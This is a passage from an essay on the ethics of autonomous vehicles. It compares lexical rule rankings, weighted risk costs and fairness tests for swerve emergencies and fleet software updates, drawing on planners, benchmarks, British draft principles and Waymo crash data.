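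Under lexical priority, the verdict depends on what the top rule measures. If it measures harm to people in general, the car swerves, because 0.30 expected deaths is less than 0.41. Censi and colleagues instead give avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding other collisions. They tested this by presenting a car's planner with two imaginary vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and crept towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions ranked equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had slightly more distance to slow down before the impact. When at-fault collisions ranked higher, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

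With the same ranking, the car would brake in the swerve case, because the pedestrian stepped out without warning and the cyclist was riding lawfully. But suppose the pedestrian was on a crossing and the car detected her too late. Hitting her would then also be the car's fault, so the car would compare the two collisions under the top rule and might swerve, even though the cyclist is no more involved than before. Ranking rules by fault therefore protects the cyclist only when someone other than the car is to blame for the emergency.

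A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, such as the duty to the pedestrian and the duty to the cyclist. In that case, neither braking nor swerving is better, and the developers have to add a ranking before the car can drive. Censi and colleagues estimate that a complete rulebook for Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals. They think national or global regulations, made after public debate, should settle the rankings that concern safety and liability.

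### Weights as exchange rates

In an earlier section, the car braked once the cyclist's death counted as more than 1.44 deaths. That figure depends on the risks in the original case. In general, the car brakes if the cyclist's weight *k* satisfies

k > (total risk if the car brakes − risk to everyone else if it swerves) / cyclist's risk if it swerves

If braking left the pedestrian with a 0.90 risk of death instead of 0.40, *k* would have to exceed (0.91 − 0.05) / 0.25, or 3.44, for the vehicle to brake. If the pedestrian's risk stayed at 0.40 but the swerve had only a 0.01 chance of killing the cyclist, *k* would have to exceed 36. Any finite weight therefore sets a level of danger to other people that justifies steering at the cyclist, whereas a prohibition would rule out steering at the cyclist however great that danger was.

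An engineer could choose a weight so large that no realistic emergency would outweigh it, but this would distort ordinary driving. Suppose *k* is 1,000 and overtaking a cyclist has a one in a billion chance of killing her. The weighted risk is a millionth of a death. At the US government's 2015 values for life and time, the car should follow her for up to 42 minutes rather than overtake. The engineer could apply the weight only in emergencies, but would then have to define an emergency, and the cyclist would lose the extra protection in ordinary driving.

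The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose crossing a line by *x* centimetres gives a car a benefit of *bx*. If the penalty is *wx*, the car stays behind the line whenever *w* is greater than *b*. If the penalty is *wx²*, the car does best by crossing the line by *b*/(2*w*) centimetres, so it crosses however large *w* is.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, Daimler Truck's subsidiary, prove a general version of this in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026). They wanted to know when weighted costs give exactly the same path as lexical priority. To follow a ranking exactly, a planner has to solve one problem for each priority level and another for performance, which takes too long for software that makes 10 to 100 decisions a second. Engineers usually approximate the ranking with widely spaced weights, such as 100:10:1 for safety, law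 and comfort.

In simulations with 25 driving rules, the weights that Hajieghrary and colleagues calibrated were nearly equal in nine of eleven kinds of scenario. Where the data did constrain the weights, comfort needed a weight of at least about 89, but the usual method gave it 10. No set of weights stayed valid throughout a driving episode, and a typical set lasted only one sampling interval. The engineers suggest monitoring the weighted planner and switching to the exact method when the two diverge, though their monitor caught only some of the lapses. So weights can reproduce a strict ranking in a particular situation, but an engineer cannot rely on one set for the whole journey.

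### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger and colleagues combine weighted costs with a ceiling and try to distribute risk fairly. Their planner generates many possible paths and predicts where other road users will go. For each path, it multiplies each person's probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do, and takes the highest value along the path as that person's risk, Rᵢ.

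The harm depends mainly on how much the collision would change a person's velocity. In a collision between A and B, the change for A is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. The planner converts this into a harm between 0 and 1:

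H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash data, so that H estimates the probability of a serious injury. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The model distinguishes people in vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists but does not include age or sex.

The cost of a path's risk is then

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

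The weights are for the designer to choose. With *n* road users, the terms are:

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | Σ Rᵢ / n | Average risk |
| J_E | Σ \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (n(n − 1)/2), over all pairs | Average difference in risk between two people |
| J_M | (highest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ ≥ 1 | Worst possible injury, whatever its probability |
| J_R | Σ rᵢRᵢ, with rᵢ from 0 up to but not including 1 | Risk to people who are responsible for it |

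A person's *r* is higher if they break a traffic rule, drive a heavy vehicle or have more room to avoid the collision. Subtracting J_R makes their risk count for less. In normal driving, the planner adds the costs of discomfort and delay to J_Risk. Geisslinger and colleagues don't recommend specific values for the weights or the ceiling, and think society should agree on them.

They ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. For comparison, they also ran a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each type of road user.

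Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner raised the car's risk slightly but greatly reduced the risk to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, although their risk was still higher than the car's. The injuries in simulated crashes broadly matched these results, except that pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this exception to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the planner redistributes the risks it estimates than that it prevents injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

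### Fair distribution in the swerve case

In the swerve case, both options would exceed any plausible ceiling, so only J_Risk matters.

| Measure | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Sum of differences between pairs of people | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Highest individual risk | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Swerving is better on every measure. J_B and J_E are the values in the first two rows divided by three, the number of people. The third row is a substitute for J_M, because the swerve case does not give the probability of a collision separately from the harm it would do. If all the weights are 1, the total cost is 0.80 for braking and 0.50 for swerving.

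The responsibility term reduces the pedestrian's share of the average risk but leaves the other two terms unchanged. Even if his *r* is almost 1, the difference between braking and swerving shrinks by only about 0.13, so the car still swerves. This assumes that J_R is divided by the number of people, as J_B is, although the preprint's formula omits this division. Without it, the first and last terms together would treat extra risk to anyone with an *r* above a third as a benefit, which Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent.

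The equality term can be worse for the cyclist than the expected-harm rule. Suppose an empty robotaxi will expose a pedestrian to a risk of 0.40 whatever it does, and can either leave a cyclist safe or expose her to the same risk. Endangering her helps nobody. It raises the average risk from 0.20 to 0.40, but it also lowers the difference between the two people's risks from 0.40 to zero. With equal weights, as in the simulations, these two terms add up to 0.60 if she is safe and 0.40 if she is in danger, so the car endangers her. (The worst possible injury is the same either way if a collision would hurt them equally badly.) The designer can avoid this by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk. But no weight on equality will capture her complaint that she was safe until the car turned towards her, because the term measures only how large the risks are.

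*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses similar cost terms to train a car by trial and error. Its "ethical" mode penalises average risk, large differences in risk and rare catastrophes, while its "selfish" mode counts only the car's own risk. The "ethical" mode treats all road users equally, so it gives no special protection to an uninvolved person.

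Geisslinger and colleagues estimate everyone's risk from the car's point of view. The planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* can switch to any other road user's point of view, and drives more cautiously when that person would find the car's plans hard to predict. This could favour braking in the swerve case, since the cyclist has little reason to expect a car to cut across her lane.

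Choosing a cost function also means choosing between kinds of fairness. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, distinguish reducing every risk by the same amount from bringing all risks to a similar level. The equality term of Geisslinger and colleagues does only the second. Menon and Alexander point out that several designs can meet the UK legal standard of reducing total risk as far as is reasonably practicable and still distribute that risk differently. They want developers to record such choices in the documents they use to argue that a system is safe, so that the people who bear the risk can find out about them.

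### Can every duty be written as a cost?

None of these planners gives the cyclist a right not to be steered at, but a designer could add a cost for steering at a cyclist. Some philosophers think any plausible moral theory can be rewritten in this way, which they call consequentialising. James Dreier argued in 1993 that a theory's duties can be represented as goals if the ranking of outcomes can differ from one agent to another. Douglas Portmore argued in 2007 that every remotely plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart that permits and forbids exactly the same acts.

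A cost function can be made to respect duties by including the act in the description of its outcome. "A cyclist dies because my car steered at her" can then be a worse outcome than "a pedestrian dies because he stepped into the road", even though one person dies in each. If designers rank the outcomes so that the permissible act always leads to the best one, a car that chooses the best outcome will do its duty.

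Not every ranking can be written as a cost function, however. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no function can represent lexical priority between two continuously varying quantities with a single real number. Each level of the first quantity would need a separate interval of the number line for the levels of the second, and the line does not have room for that many separate intervals. A designer can get round this by treating very small differences as ties, but must then decide how large a difference in someone's risk the car may ignore.

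A cost function that counts breaches of duty can also recommend committing one breach to prevent several. Suppose a fault will make five of a company's cars steer at cyclists tomorrow and kill them, and its engineers can find the fault in time only by having one car steer at and kill a cyclist today. If the cost function counts the company's breaches, the car should kill the cyclist, because one breach is better than five. Most deontologists would say that the company may not do this. Making the ranking relative to each company does not help, because the same company is responsible for all six breaches. To forbid the killing, the cost function has to count only the breach that the car would commit now.

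A designer can make the cost function count a breach of duty today as three deaths, but the function still counts deaths tomorrow as ordinary harm, so five deaths tomorrow outweigh the breach.

In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown replied to the consequentialisers that consequentialism would have no content if every theory counted as consequentialist. He argued that a consequentialist theory must use the same ranking of outcomes for everyone, must always leave at least one permissible option, and must not give verdicts that no consistent ranking could produce. A theory that forbids each company to breach its duty, even to prevent more breaches by others, fails the first condition. Dreier and Portmore allow rankings that differ between agents, so part of the dispute is over what to call consequentialism. An engineer can ignore that question, but she faces a similar problem in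 practice. If she knows only that a car minimises costs, she can predict almost nothing about how it will behave until she learns what the costs are and whose breaches they include.

The reason for the duty also matters. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats ethical theories as efficient strategies for agents who lack the time or computing power to work out all the consequences of their actions. On that view, a duty not to steer at cyclists would be a shortcut, and a car that could predict every consequence would no longer need it. If steering at an uninvolved person is wrong in itself, the duty holds however well the car can predict. Two companies could therefore start with the same penalty for steering at cyclists, but for different reasons, and disagree about whether to keep it once their sensors improved.

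### Ranked norms and rescue robots

In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) turn ranked norms into finite weights and test whether software can learn to follow the norms. Their benchmark contains 98 problems based on the trolley problem, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal on a grid. In one problem, the robot can let a trolley kill five people, pull a lever so that the trolley kills three others instead, or push one person in front of the trolley. If the norm against pushing someone to their death ranks above the norm of minimising harm, the robot should pull the lever.

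The lowest-ranked norm has a weight of 1. To get each higher norm's weight, the designer adds 1 to the sum of the weights below it, then divides by the smallest difference they consider significant. If that difference is 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and adding a third norm at the top gives it a weight of 20,200. These weights are still exchange rates between norms. With two norms, a policy loses 0.8 points for a 0.4% chance of pushing someone to their death, but it can make up for that by preventing all five deaths, which gains it a full point.

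During training, the robot receives the full penalty for breaking a norm such as "do not push" only the first time it does so in each run. Pushing a second person adds no penalty under that norm, although it may add one under the norm of minimising harm. This is a poor way to represent a duty owed to each person, since the second victim has as much right not to be pushed as the first. A designer could fix this by penalising every breach, but minimising the total penalty would then allow the robot to commit one breach to prevent five.

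Rosen and colleagues report scores for 14 combinations of problem and ranking. A learner that subtracted a weighted moral cost from its reward came first in all of them, with scores from 0.79 to 0.996 out of 1. Its highest score was only slightly better than that of random actions, which scored 0.955 on the same problem. One method that tried to keep the moral cost below a limit scored between 0.47 and 0.91. Another such method scored lower than random actions in 13 of the 14 combinations, including 0.02 on the standard switch problem, where random actions scored 0.30. The results mostly compare training methods, but they also show that writing a limit into the training objective does not guarantee that the robot will learn to stay within it.

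In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo study a vehicle that a user has sent to rescue a particular person. They ran five versions of its software in 1,000 random scenarios, each on a 20 by 20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. The vehicle could carry two people, and each victim had to be picked up within 45 units of time. Entering a hazard zone always broke a norm, and in half of the experiment it also took five extra units of time. The table gives the results from the half without this delay.

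| Version | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 51% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81% |

When hazard zones caused delays, the amoral version completed only 73% of its assigned rescues, while the deontic and dutiful versions, which obeyed the norm of avoiding the zones, still completed 81%. When the zones caused no delays, avoiding them led to 19 fewer rescues in every hundred. The zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, so this is roughly the loss one would expect if the vehicle never reached victims inside them. A hard constraint of this kind can stop the vehicle from helping the person it was sent to save, even when breaking the constraint would injure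 nobody else.

The dutiful version stops for someone else only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and makes at most one such stop. Without the delay, it rescued an average of 1.54 people, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic version. This might seem to show that keeping a commitment saves more lives than calculating consequences, but the calculation is short-sighted. The software uses the formula

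U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

and compares the present with the moment just after it picks up the extra victim. It gains 50 points for carrying that person at once, but does not count the assigned victim's death if it would come later. A utilitarian planner that looked further ahead would subtract 100 points for that death and might turn down the same detours. What Muñoz-Avila and colleagues do show is that a ban on hazard zones does not protect the assigned victim. The designers had to write that commitment in separately.

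### Conforming to a duty and acting from it

Kant distinguished doing what duty requires from doing it because duty requires it. His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price only because honesty is good for business. Consequentialising a theory of duty can at most reproduce what the theory requires, not its reasons for requiring it. That may be enough for a car, which on most accounts has no motives, but Kant's distinction still applies to the company that sets the car's cost function. If the company penalises steering at cyclists only because their families would sue, it has a reason to lower the penalty when courts award smaller damages, which it would not have if it thought it owed cyclists this protection.

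Reasons also affect how a system responds in cases nobody planned for. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained copies of a small language model on answers that another model had revised to fit a written constitution. Each copy's constitution was consequentialist, deontological, based on virtues or based on obedience to humans. When the training examples covered a wide range of harmful requests, the consequentialist and deontological models did not differ significantly in how often they gave unsafe answers. But when asked about statements of ethical belief, each endorsed its own theory more readily than the other did.

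The models' behaviour diverged when the training was narrower. When all the safety examples concerned harassment, the consequentialist model was significantly safer than the others on a general test. Del Pinal and colleagues also trained the models on another narrow set of examples, from which they had removed misinformation. The consequentialist model then did worse on requests for misinformation than the deontological and virtue models, although the three had done equally well after the broad training. None of the tests involved choosing who should bear a risk, and a model that endorses a statement about duty may not act on it. The results still give some reason to doubt that two systems that behave alike in familiar cases will do so in new ones. A regulator who wants to know whether a car will respect a duty should therefore test it in emergencies that its designers did not use to set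 the weights.

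## May a safer fleet raise the risk to one group?

In the software update case, the update would cut the deaths caused by a company's fleet from 12 to nine a year but raise cyclists' deaths from two to four. This could happen without any car steering at anyone, so a ban on endangering uninvolved people in emergencies does not settle whether the company may install the update.

### Three tests

Under a total-risk test, an update is acceptable if it lowers expected deaths overall, which this one does. Under a group test, no group may end up at higher risk. The update fails this test because a cyclist's yearly risk of death rises from 2 in 100,000 to 4. Under a ceiling test, nobody's risk may exceed a fixed limit. If the limit is 3 in 100,000, the update fails. If it is 10 in 100,000, the average cyclist is well below it. But the risk to a courier who rides four times as far as average might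 rise from 8 in 100,000 to 16, and a regulator who checked only the average would miss that she is over the limit.

The total-risk test would allow an update that killed a hundred more cyclists if it saved a hundred and one other people. The group test is too strict, because it would block an update that saved a thousand car occupants but killed one more cyclist every ten years. Its result also depends on how the regulator defines the groups. If pedestrians and cyclists form a single group, their deaths rise from six to seven, an increase of 17% instead of the doubling for cyclists alone. If the regulator divides cyclists by age, city and time of day, almost any update will make some group worse off. The ceiling test allows any increase in risk that stays below the limit. With a ceiling of 10 in 100,000, the company could raise the average cyclist's risk from 2 to 9 in 100,000 for no benefit.

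### Compared with what?

Suppose human drivers covering the same distance as the fleet would kill 24 occupants, 12 pedestrians and eight cyclists a year. The update then looks quite different depending on the baseline.

| Test | Compared with the previous software | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Lower total | Pass: deaths fall from 12 to 9 | Pass: deaths fall from 44 to 9 |
| No group worse off | Fail: cyclists' deaths rise from 2 to 4 | Pass: cyclists' deaths fall from 8 to 4 |
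| Ceiling of 3 in 100,000 | Fail: cyclists face 4 in 100,000 | The same, because a ceiling needs no baseline |

Human drivers are the natural comparison when a government decides whether to admit the fleet. But when the company decides whether to install the update, it is choosing between the old software and the new, since no human driver will take over if it declines. A company that always compared its fleet with human drivers could also make the cars more aggressive every year, until cyclists were no safer than before the fleet arrived.

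However, using the previous software as the baseline penalises a company for having treated cyclists well. If a rival entered the market with software identical to the update, nobody could object that it had raised cyclists' risk compared with its own earlier version. The first company would have to keep protecting cyclists better than its rival, even though three more people would die each year as a result.

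The choice of denominator can also reverse the result. Suppose the fleet drove a billion miles a year before the update and drives 2.5 billion after it because the new software is so popular. If cyclists' deaths rise from two to four a year, the rate falls from 2 per billion miles to 1.6. The company can truthfully report a 20% improvement in the rate per mile, even though each cyclist's yearly risk from its cars has doubled.

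Whether cyclists are worse off then depends on where the extra miles came from. If they replaced human driving, which in this example kills eight cyclists per billion miles, they prevented 12 cyclist deaths. If the new passengers would otherwise have taken the train, they prevented none. A per-person death rate is therefore most informative when it counts deaths from all traffic.

Even a plain count of deaths can mislead if people change how they travel. If half the cyclists gave up cycling after the update, cyclist deaths would fall back to the original two a year, but everyone still cycling would face twice the risk they faced before. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a British charity, argues in *Automated vehicles* (2025) that regulators should count it as a harm when people avoid walking or cycling out of fear of automated vehicles.

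### The British draft principles

Britain's Department for Transport has proposed a rule on this question. Its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which opened on 17 June, contains ten draft safety principles. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to them when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The general standard is that vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The department distinguishes these drivers from average drivers because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

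Under Principle 6, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all". This includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users and "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". When risks occur, the vehicle should seek to minimise potential harm. Under Principle 7, vehicles should also interact safely with everyone, particularly people most at risk in a collision.

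The draft does not define "disproportionate", and the word has several plausible readings.

| An increase is disproportionate if it ... | In the software update case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| is large compared with the group's earlier risk | A cyclist's risk doubles | Forbidden |
| is large compared with the gain to others | Two more cyclists and five fewer other people die | Allowed, unless a cyclist's death counts as more than 2.5 other deaths |
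| gives the group far more than its share of the harm | Cyclists are 5% of the people, and go from 17% of the deaths to 44% | Forbidden |
| is more than the gain requires | It depends on whether engineers could save the same people without endangering cyclists | Open |

Comparing the increase with the gain to others turns the principle into a weighted total, which would give cyclists little protection beyond what the total-risk test already gives. Comparing it with the group's earlier risk protects too much, since a group that started with almost no risk could block a very beneficial change. The last reading seems the most useful, because the company would have to look for a better version and show why it could not use one. But it would permit any unavoidable increase, so it also needs an upper limit.

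The department's own explanation suggests a stricter standard than any of these. The department writes that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, which is the group test. If the department means this, it should remove the word "disproportionate" from the draft, because the word implies that some increases in risk are acceptable.

In the swerve case, a car that follows the instruction to minimise harm will steer at the cyclist, and a fleet that always did so would raise the risk to cyclists as a group. The draft does not rank minimising harm in each emergency against avoiding a disproportionate increase in one group's risk.

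The baseline is also unclear. Under the Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, the principles must aim to make road safety better than it would otherwise be. Before a company launches its fleet, the comparison is presumably with human drivers, but once the fleet is on the road, it is arguably with the same fleet running its old software. The department left software updates out of the principles because it thinks other parts of the regulatory system suit them better. A harmful update might therefore be discovered only through later monitoring.

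The wording may still change. The consultation ran until 9 September and, depending on the outcome, the final statement will go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The government cannot authorise any self-driving vehicle until the statement has effect (explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*).

International rules are at a similar stage. In June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved a regulation on automated driving systems with the support of the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain (Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the relevant agreement object by the end of January 2027. The regulation requires systems to be at least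 as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. A fleet could meet that standard overall while one group faced more risk, unless regulators decided that shifting risk onto a group was itself unreasonable.

### What fleet data show

The best data broken down by group come from Waymo. The Department for Transport cites the company's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's newer figures match the data Quartz (2026) reported, which cover more than 220 million miles in five cities up to March 2026.

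| Injury crashes involving | Reduction to January 2025 | Reduction to March 2026 | Crashes implied by the newer figures | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 92% | 93% | About 6 instead of 82 | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclists | 82% | 84% | About 9 instead of 57 | 70% to 93% |
| Motorcyclists | 82% | 84% | About 6 instead of 38 | 66% to 94% |

The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's results, not reported by Waymo. If 48 fewer cyclist crashes are an 84% reduction, human drivers would have had about 57 and Waymo had about nine. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's small counts but not for errors in the human benchmark. Waymo's record has since grown to over 270 million miles, through June 2026, with injury crashes of all kinds still 82% below the benchmark.

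Even at the lower ends of the intervals, these reductions leave each group far safer than with human drivers, so the fleet passes the group test for all three groups against that baseline. Cyclists seem to have gained less than pedestrians. If that difference is real, their risk relative to pedestrians has more than doubled, even though both groups are safer. But the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

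The figures are much less informative about a change from one software version to the next, because they pool years of driving. Suppose an update had doubled the rate of cyclist injuries for the last tenth of those 220 million miles. The total would rise from about nine crashes to ten, and the reported reduction would fall from 84% to 82%, a change nobody would notice. Deaths are rarer still. In the software update case, where two cyclists die in an average year, there is a 14% chance of four or more deaths in any one year even if the company changes nothing. The rarity of these events is a good reason to collect evidence on near misses, which RoSPA wants the law to require companies to report. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical safety target partly because early British fleets will be too small to test one.

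The human benchmark is also lower than the British standard, because it includes impaired and distracted drivers. Under Principle 10 of the draft, comparisons should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, on comparable roads. Waymo's cars drive in American cities that the company has mapped in advance.

Total injuries can fall even if people outside the car are no better protected. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint by Jang (2026), compares crash reports from all American operators with police data on human drivers. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars involved an injury, compared with 66% of those with human drivers. But about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Among crashes with occupied driverless cars, 44% involved an injury, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference. The comparison includes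 only cars that crashed, so it does not show how often each kind of car crashes.

Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. Good driving could explain this, but so could abrupt braking, which would shift risk onto the people behind. Automated cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact slightly less often than human-driven ones, which gives no sign of abrupt braking.

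Some shifted harm may never appear in a company's crash records. If an automated car swerves and a truck driver hits someone else while avoiding it, the car may not count as involved in the crash. A regulator looking for shifted harm would need to examine crashes near automated cars as well as those recorded as involving them.

### Groups within groups

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on images of real streets and found that they missed children considerably more often than adults. An average across all pedestrians may therefore not reflect the risk to children. The detectors were research systems working from camera images. Commercial cars often combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so the result does not show that any robotaxi has the same weakness.

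Suppose that nine in ten pedestrians are adults and the rest are children. An update cuts the share of adults that a detector misses from 2% to 1%, but raises the share of children it misses from 4% to 6%. The share of all pedestrians missed falls from 2.2% to 1.5%, so the update passes a group test that treats pedestrians as one group but fails if children are counted separately. Unlike the courier, who faces more risk because she rides further, a child on the same pavement as an adult gets less protection from the same car.

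This kind of disparity is easier to object to than the one in the software update case, at least when better training data would fix it. Leaving children at higher risk then benefits no one except the company, which saves money.

### What makers owe to people outside the car

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson starts from each person's right not to be exposed to risk by others. He argues that exposing someone is acceptable only if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that also works to her advantage. This condition applies to each person rather than to totals, so benefits to other people cannot justify the exposure on their own.

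Whether a cyclist benefits from the system depends on what counts as the system. If it is the whole fleet, she benefits, because human drivers would be more dangerous to her. If it is the update, she bears the extra risk and gets nothing in return unless she also walks or rides in the cars often enough. If it is modern transport as a whole, nearly everybody benefits from ambulances and deliveries, so the condition would excuse almost anything, and the requirement of fairness would have to rule out most of the unacceptable risks. It is hard to call a practice fair if it makes car occupants safer every year and cyclists less safe, even if cyclists are still better off than they would be without automated cars.

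In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that makers have a duty to distribute risk fairly. He says they should program cars so that everyone whom motor vehicles might harm faces an equal share of the risk, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Lowering everyone's risk is one such reason, and he thinks lowering the total risk is another, even if some people do not gain. He would therefore generally accept unequal risks when they are necessary to save more lives.

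Berkey expects few conflicts between equality and minimising total harm, because people rarely know in advance which side of a future crash they will be on. This assumption is plausible for the occupants of different cars. It is less plausible for regular cyclists, as is Gogoll and Müller's similar assumption.

He also suggests, without defending the point in detail, that pedestrians and cyclists may be entitled to more than an equal share of safety. Pedestrians impose no risk on others just by using the road, and cyclists impose little. People who choose to ride in cars impose a lot, so it seems fair that they bear more of the danger cars create. On this view, it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even to protect several occupants.

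This counts heavily against the software update. Four of the five deaths it prevents are among car occupants, while among pedestrians and cyclists it causes one more death than it prevents. Berkey does not say how much extra weight the safety of pedestrians and cyclists should have, so his view does not settle whether the update is acceptable. An update that endangered cyclists to protect pedestrians would clearly be easier to defend than one that endangered cyclists to protect passengers.

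Berkey considers the objection that nobody can complain about a fleet that makes everyone safer than they are now. He agrees that such a fleet would be better than keeping human drivers. But he doubts that makers face only those two options, since they could usually build a fleet that was safer and fairer. The same reply applies to a company that defends its update by comparing it with human drivers.

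### How people divide the risk

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, tested how members of the public would distribute risk in ordinary traffic. They recruited 4,104 people in Germany and kept the 1,807 who correctly answered two questions about the task. Each participant saw one of 29 traffic situations in which an automated car was driving between two other road users, and chose the car's position from 99 steps between them. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The middle position made a collision least likely, and moving the car closer to one side raised the risk to the road user on that side.

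When each neighbouring car carried one person, participants put the automated car almost exactly in the middle. When one neighbouring car carried more people, participants tended to move the automated car away from it, accepting a higher chance of a collision to make the deadlier collision less likely. The shift was small, about two steps for each one-point rise in the ratio of passengers. Participants who imagined themselves inside the automated car chose much the same positions, although leaving the middle raised their own risk.

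Participants gave cyclists slightly more room. When the choice was between one cyclist and a car with one occupant, the difference fell short of statistical significance. It was significant when the car carried four or five people, because participants moved towards the cyclist less than they had towards a car with one occupant. Since every collision was fatal to everyone involved, the cyclist's greater fragility cannot explain this. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may deserve the extra room because they endanger others less, which is close to Berkey's argument.

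The results give some support to both the total-risk test and special protection for cyclists. They are weaker evidence about the software update, because participants positioned one car once, without knowing that the same group would bear the extra risk every year. More than half of the original sample also failed the questions, so those who remained may not represent the public well. Krügel and Uhl propose that software trained on a representative sample's judgements could serve as a kind of aggregate consensus. But if cyclists are a small minority, their objections will barely change the average, even though the company has to justify the update to them.

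### Compensation and safer streets

The company might try to compensate the cyclists for the extra risk. At the US government's 2015 value for preventing a death, $9.4 million, the update imposes a loss equivalent to $188 a year on each cyclist, or $18.8 million on the whole group. It is worth $47 million to occupants and pedestrians, who could pay the cyclists in full and still be $28.2 million better off.

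The possibility of compensation is no answer to a cyclist who receives none. Actual payments would be better, but two more cyclists would still die every year, and the money would be of no use to them. A cyclist might also refuse $188 if asked, and the company cannot easily exempt one person from its software. Payment is a good reply to a complaint about losing money, but the cyclist is complaining that she is less safe.

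The company could offset the added risk to cyclists by making streets safer. Suppose it spends the $18.8 million on protected cycle lanes, which halve cyclists' deaths. After the update, two cyclists would die each year, as before, and total deaths would fall to seven, so the combined plan passes the group test. But if the city was going to build the lanes anyway, cyclists' deaths would have fallen to one without the update, so the update still doubles their risk. The lanes resolve the complaint only if they are built because of the update, and only once they are open. Engineers can update a fleet overnight, but a city may take years to build a network of lanes.

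In the meantime, the company could keep the old software on the streets where cyclists are most exposed. Suppose those streets account for 90% of the extra cyclist deaths but only 30% of the other lives saved. A partial update would cause an average of 0.2 more cyclist deaths a year and save 3.5 other people. That is a net saving of 3.3 lives a year, compared with three for the full update. Even the total-risk test would therefore favour the partial update, and most of the risk that the full update adds for cyclists would be unnecessary to achieve the gain.

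## Does a system owe more to its own passengers, patients or users?

Most of the people the software update would save are passengers in the company's own cars, while the people it endangers are cyclists. The company might defend the update by saying that it owes its passengers more than cyclists. It would be claiming a special duty, which is one that arises from a relationship, like those of parents to their children and doctors to their patients.

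The expected-harm rule ignores whether a person at risk is the system's own passenger, so it includes no special duties unless a designer adds them. W. D. Ross objected in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that utilitarians neglect "the highly personal character of duty". He thought that relations such as those between promiser and promisee, or parent and child, could each be the basis of a duty.

A consequentialist can accept special duties as a division of labour. Swimmers are safer when one lifeguard has the job of watching them than when everybody on the beach shares it. Robert Goodin defended this kind of view in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). On this view, giving passengers priority is justified only if it reduces harm overall. It probably does for seat belts and door locks, which only the company can check. Priority is harder to justify this way in an emergency,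 when the same software controls the risk to both passengers and pedestrians.

### The case for putting passengers first

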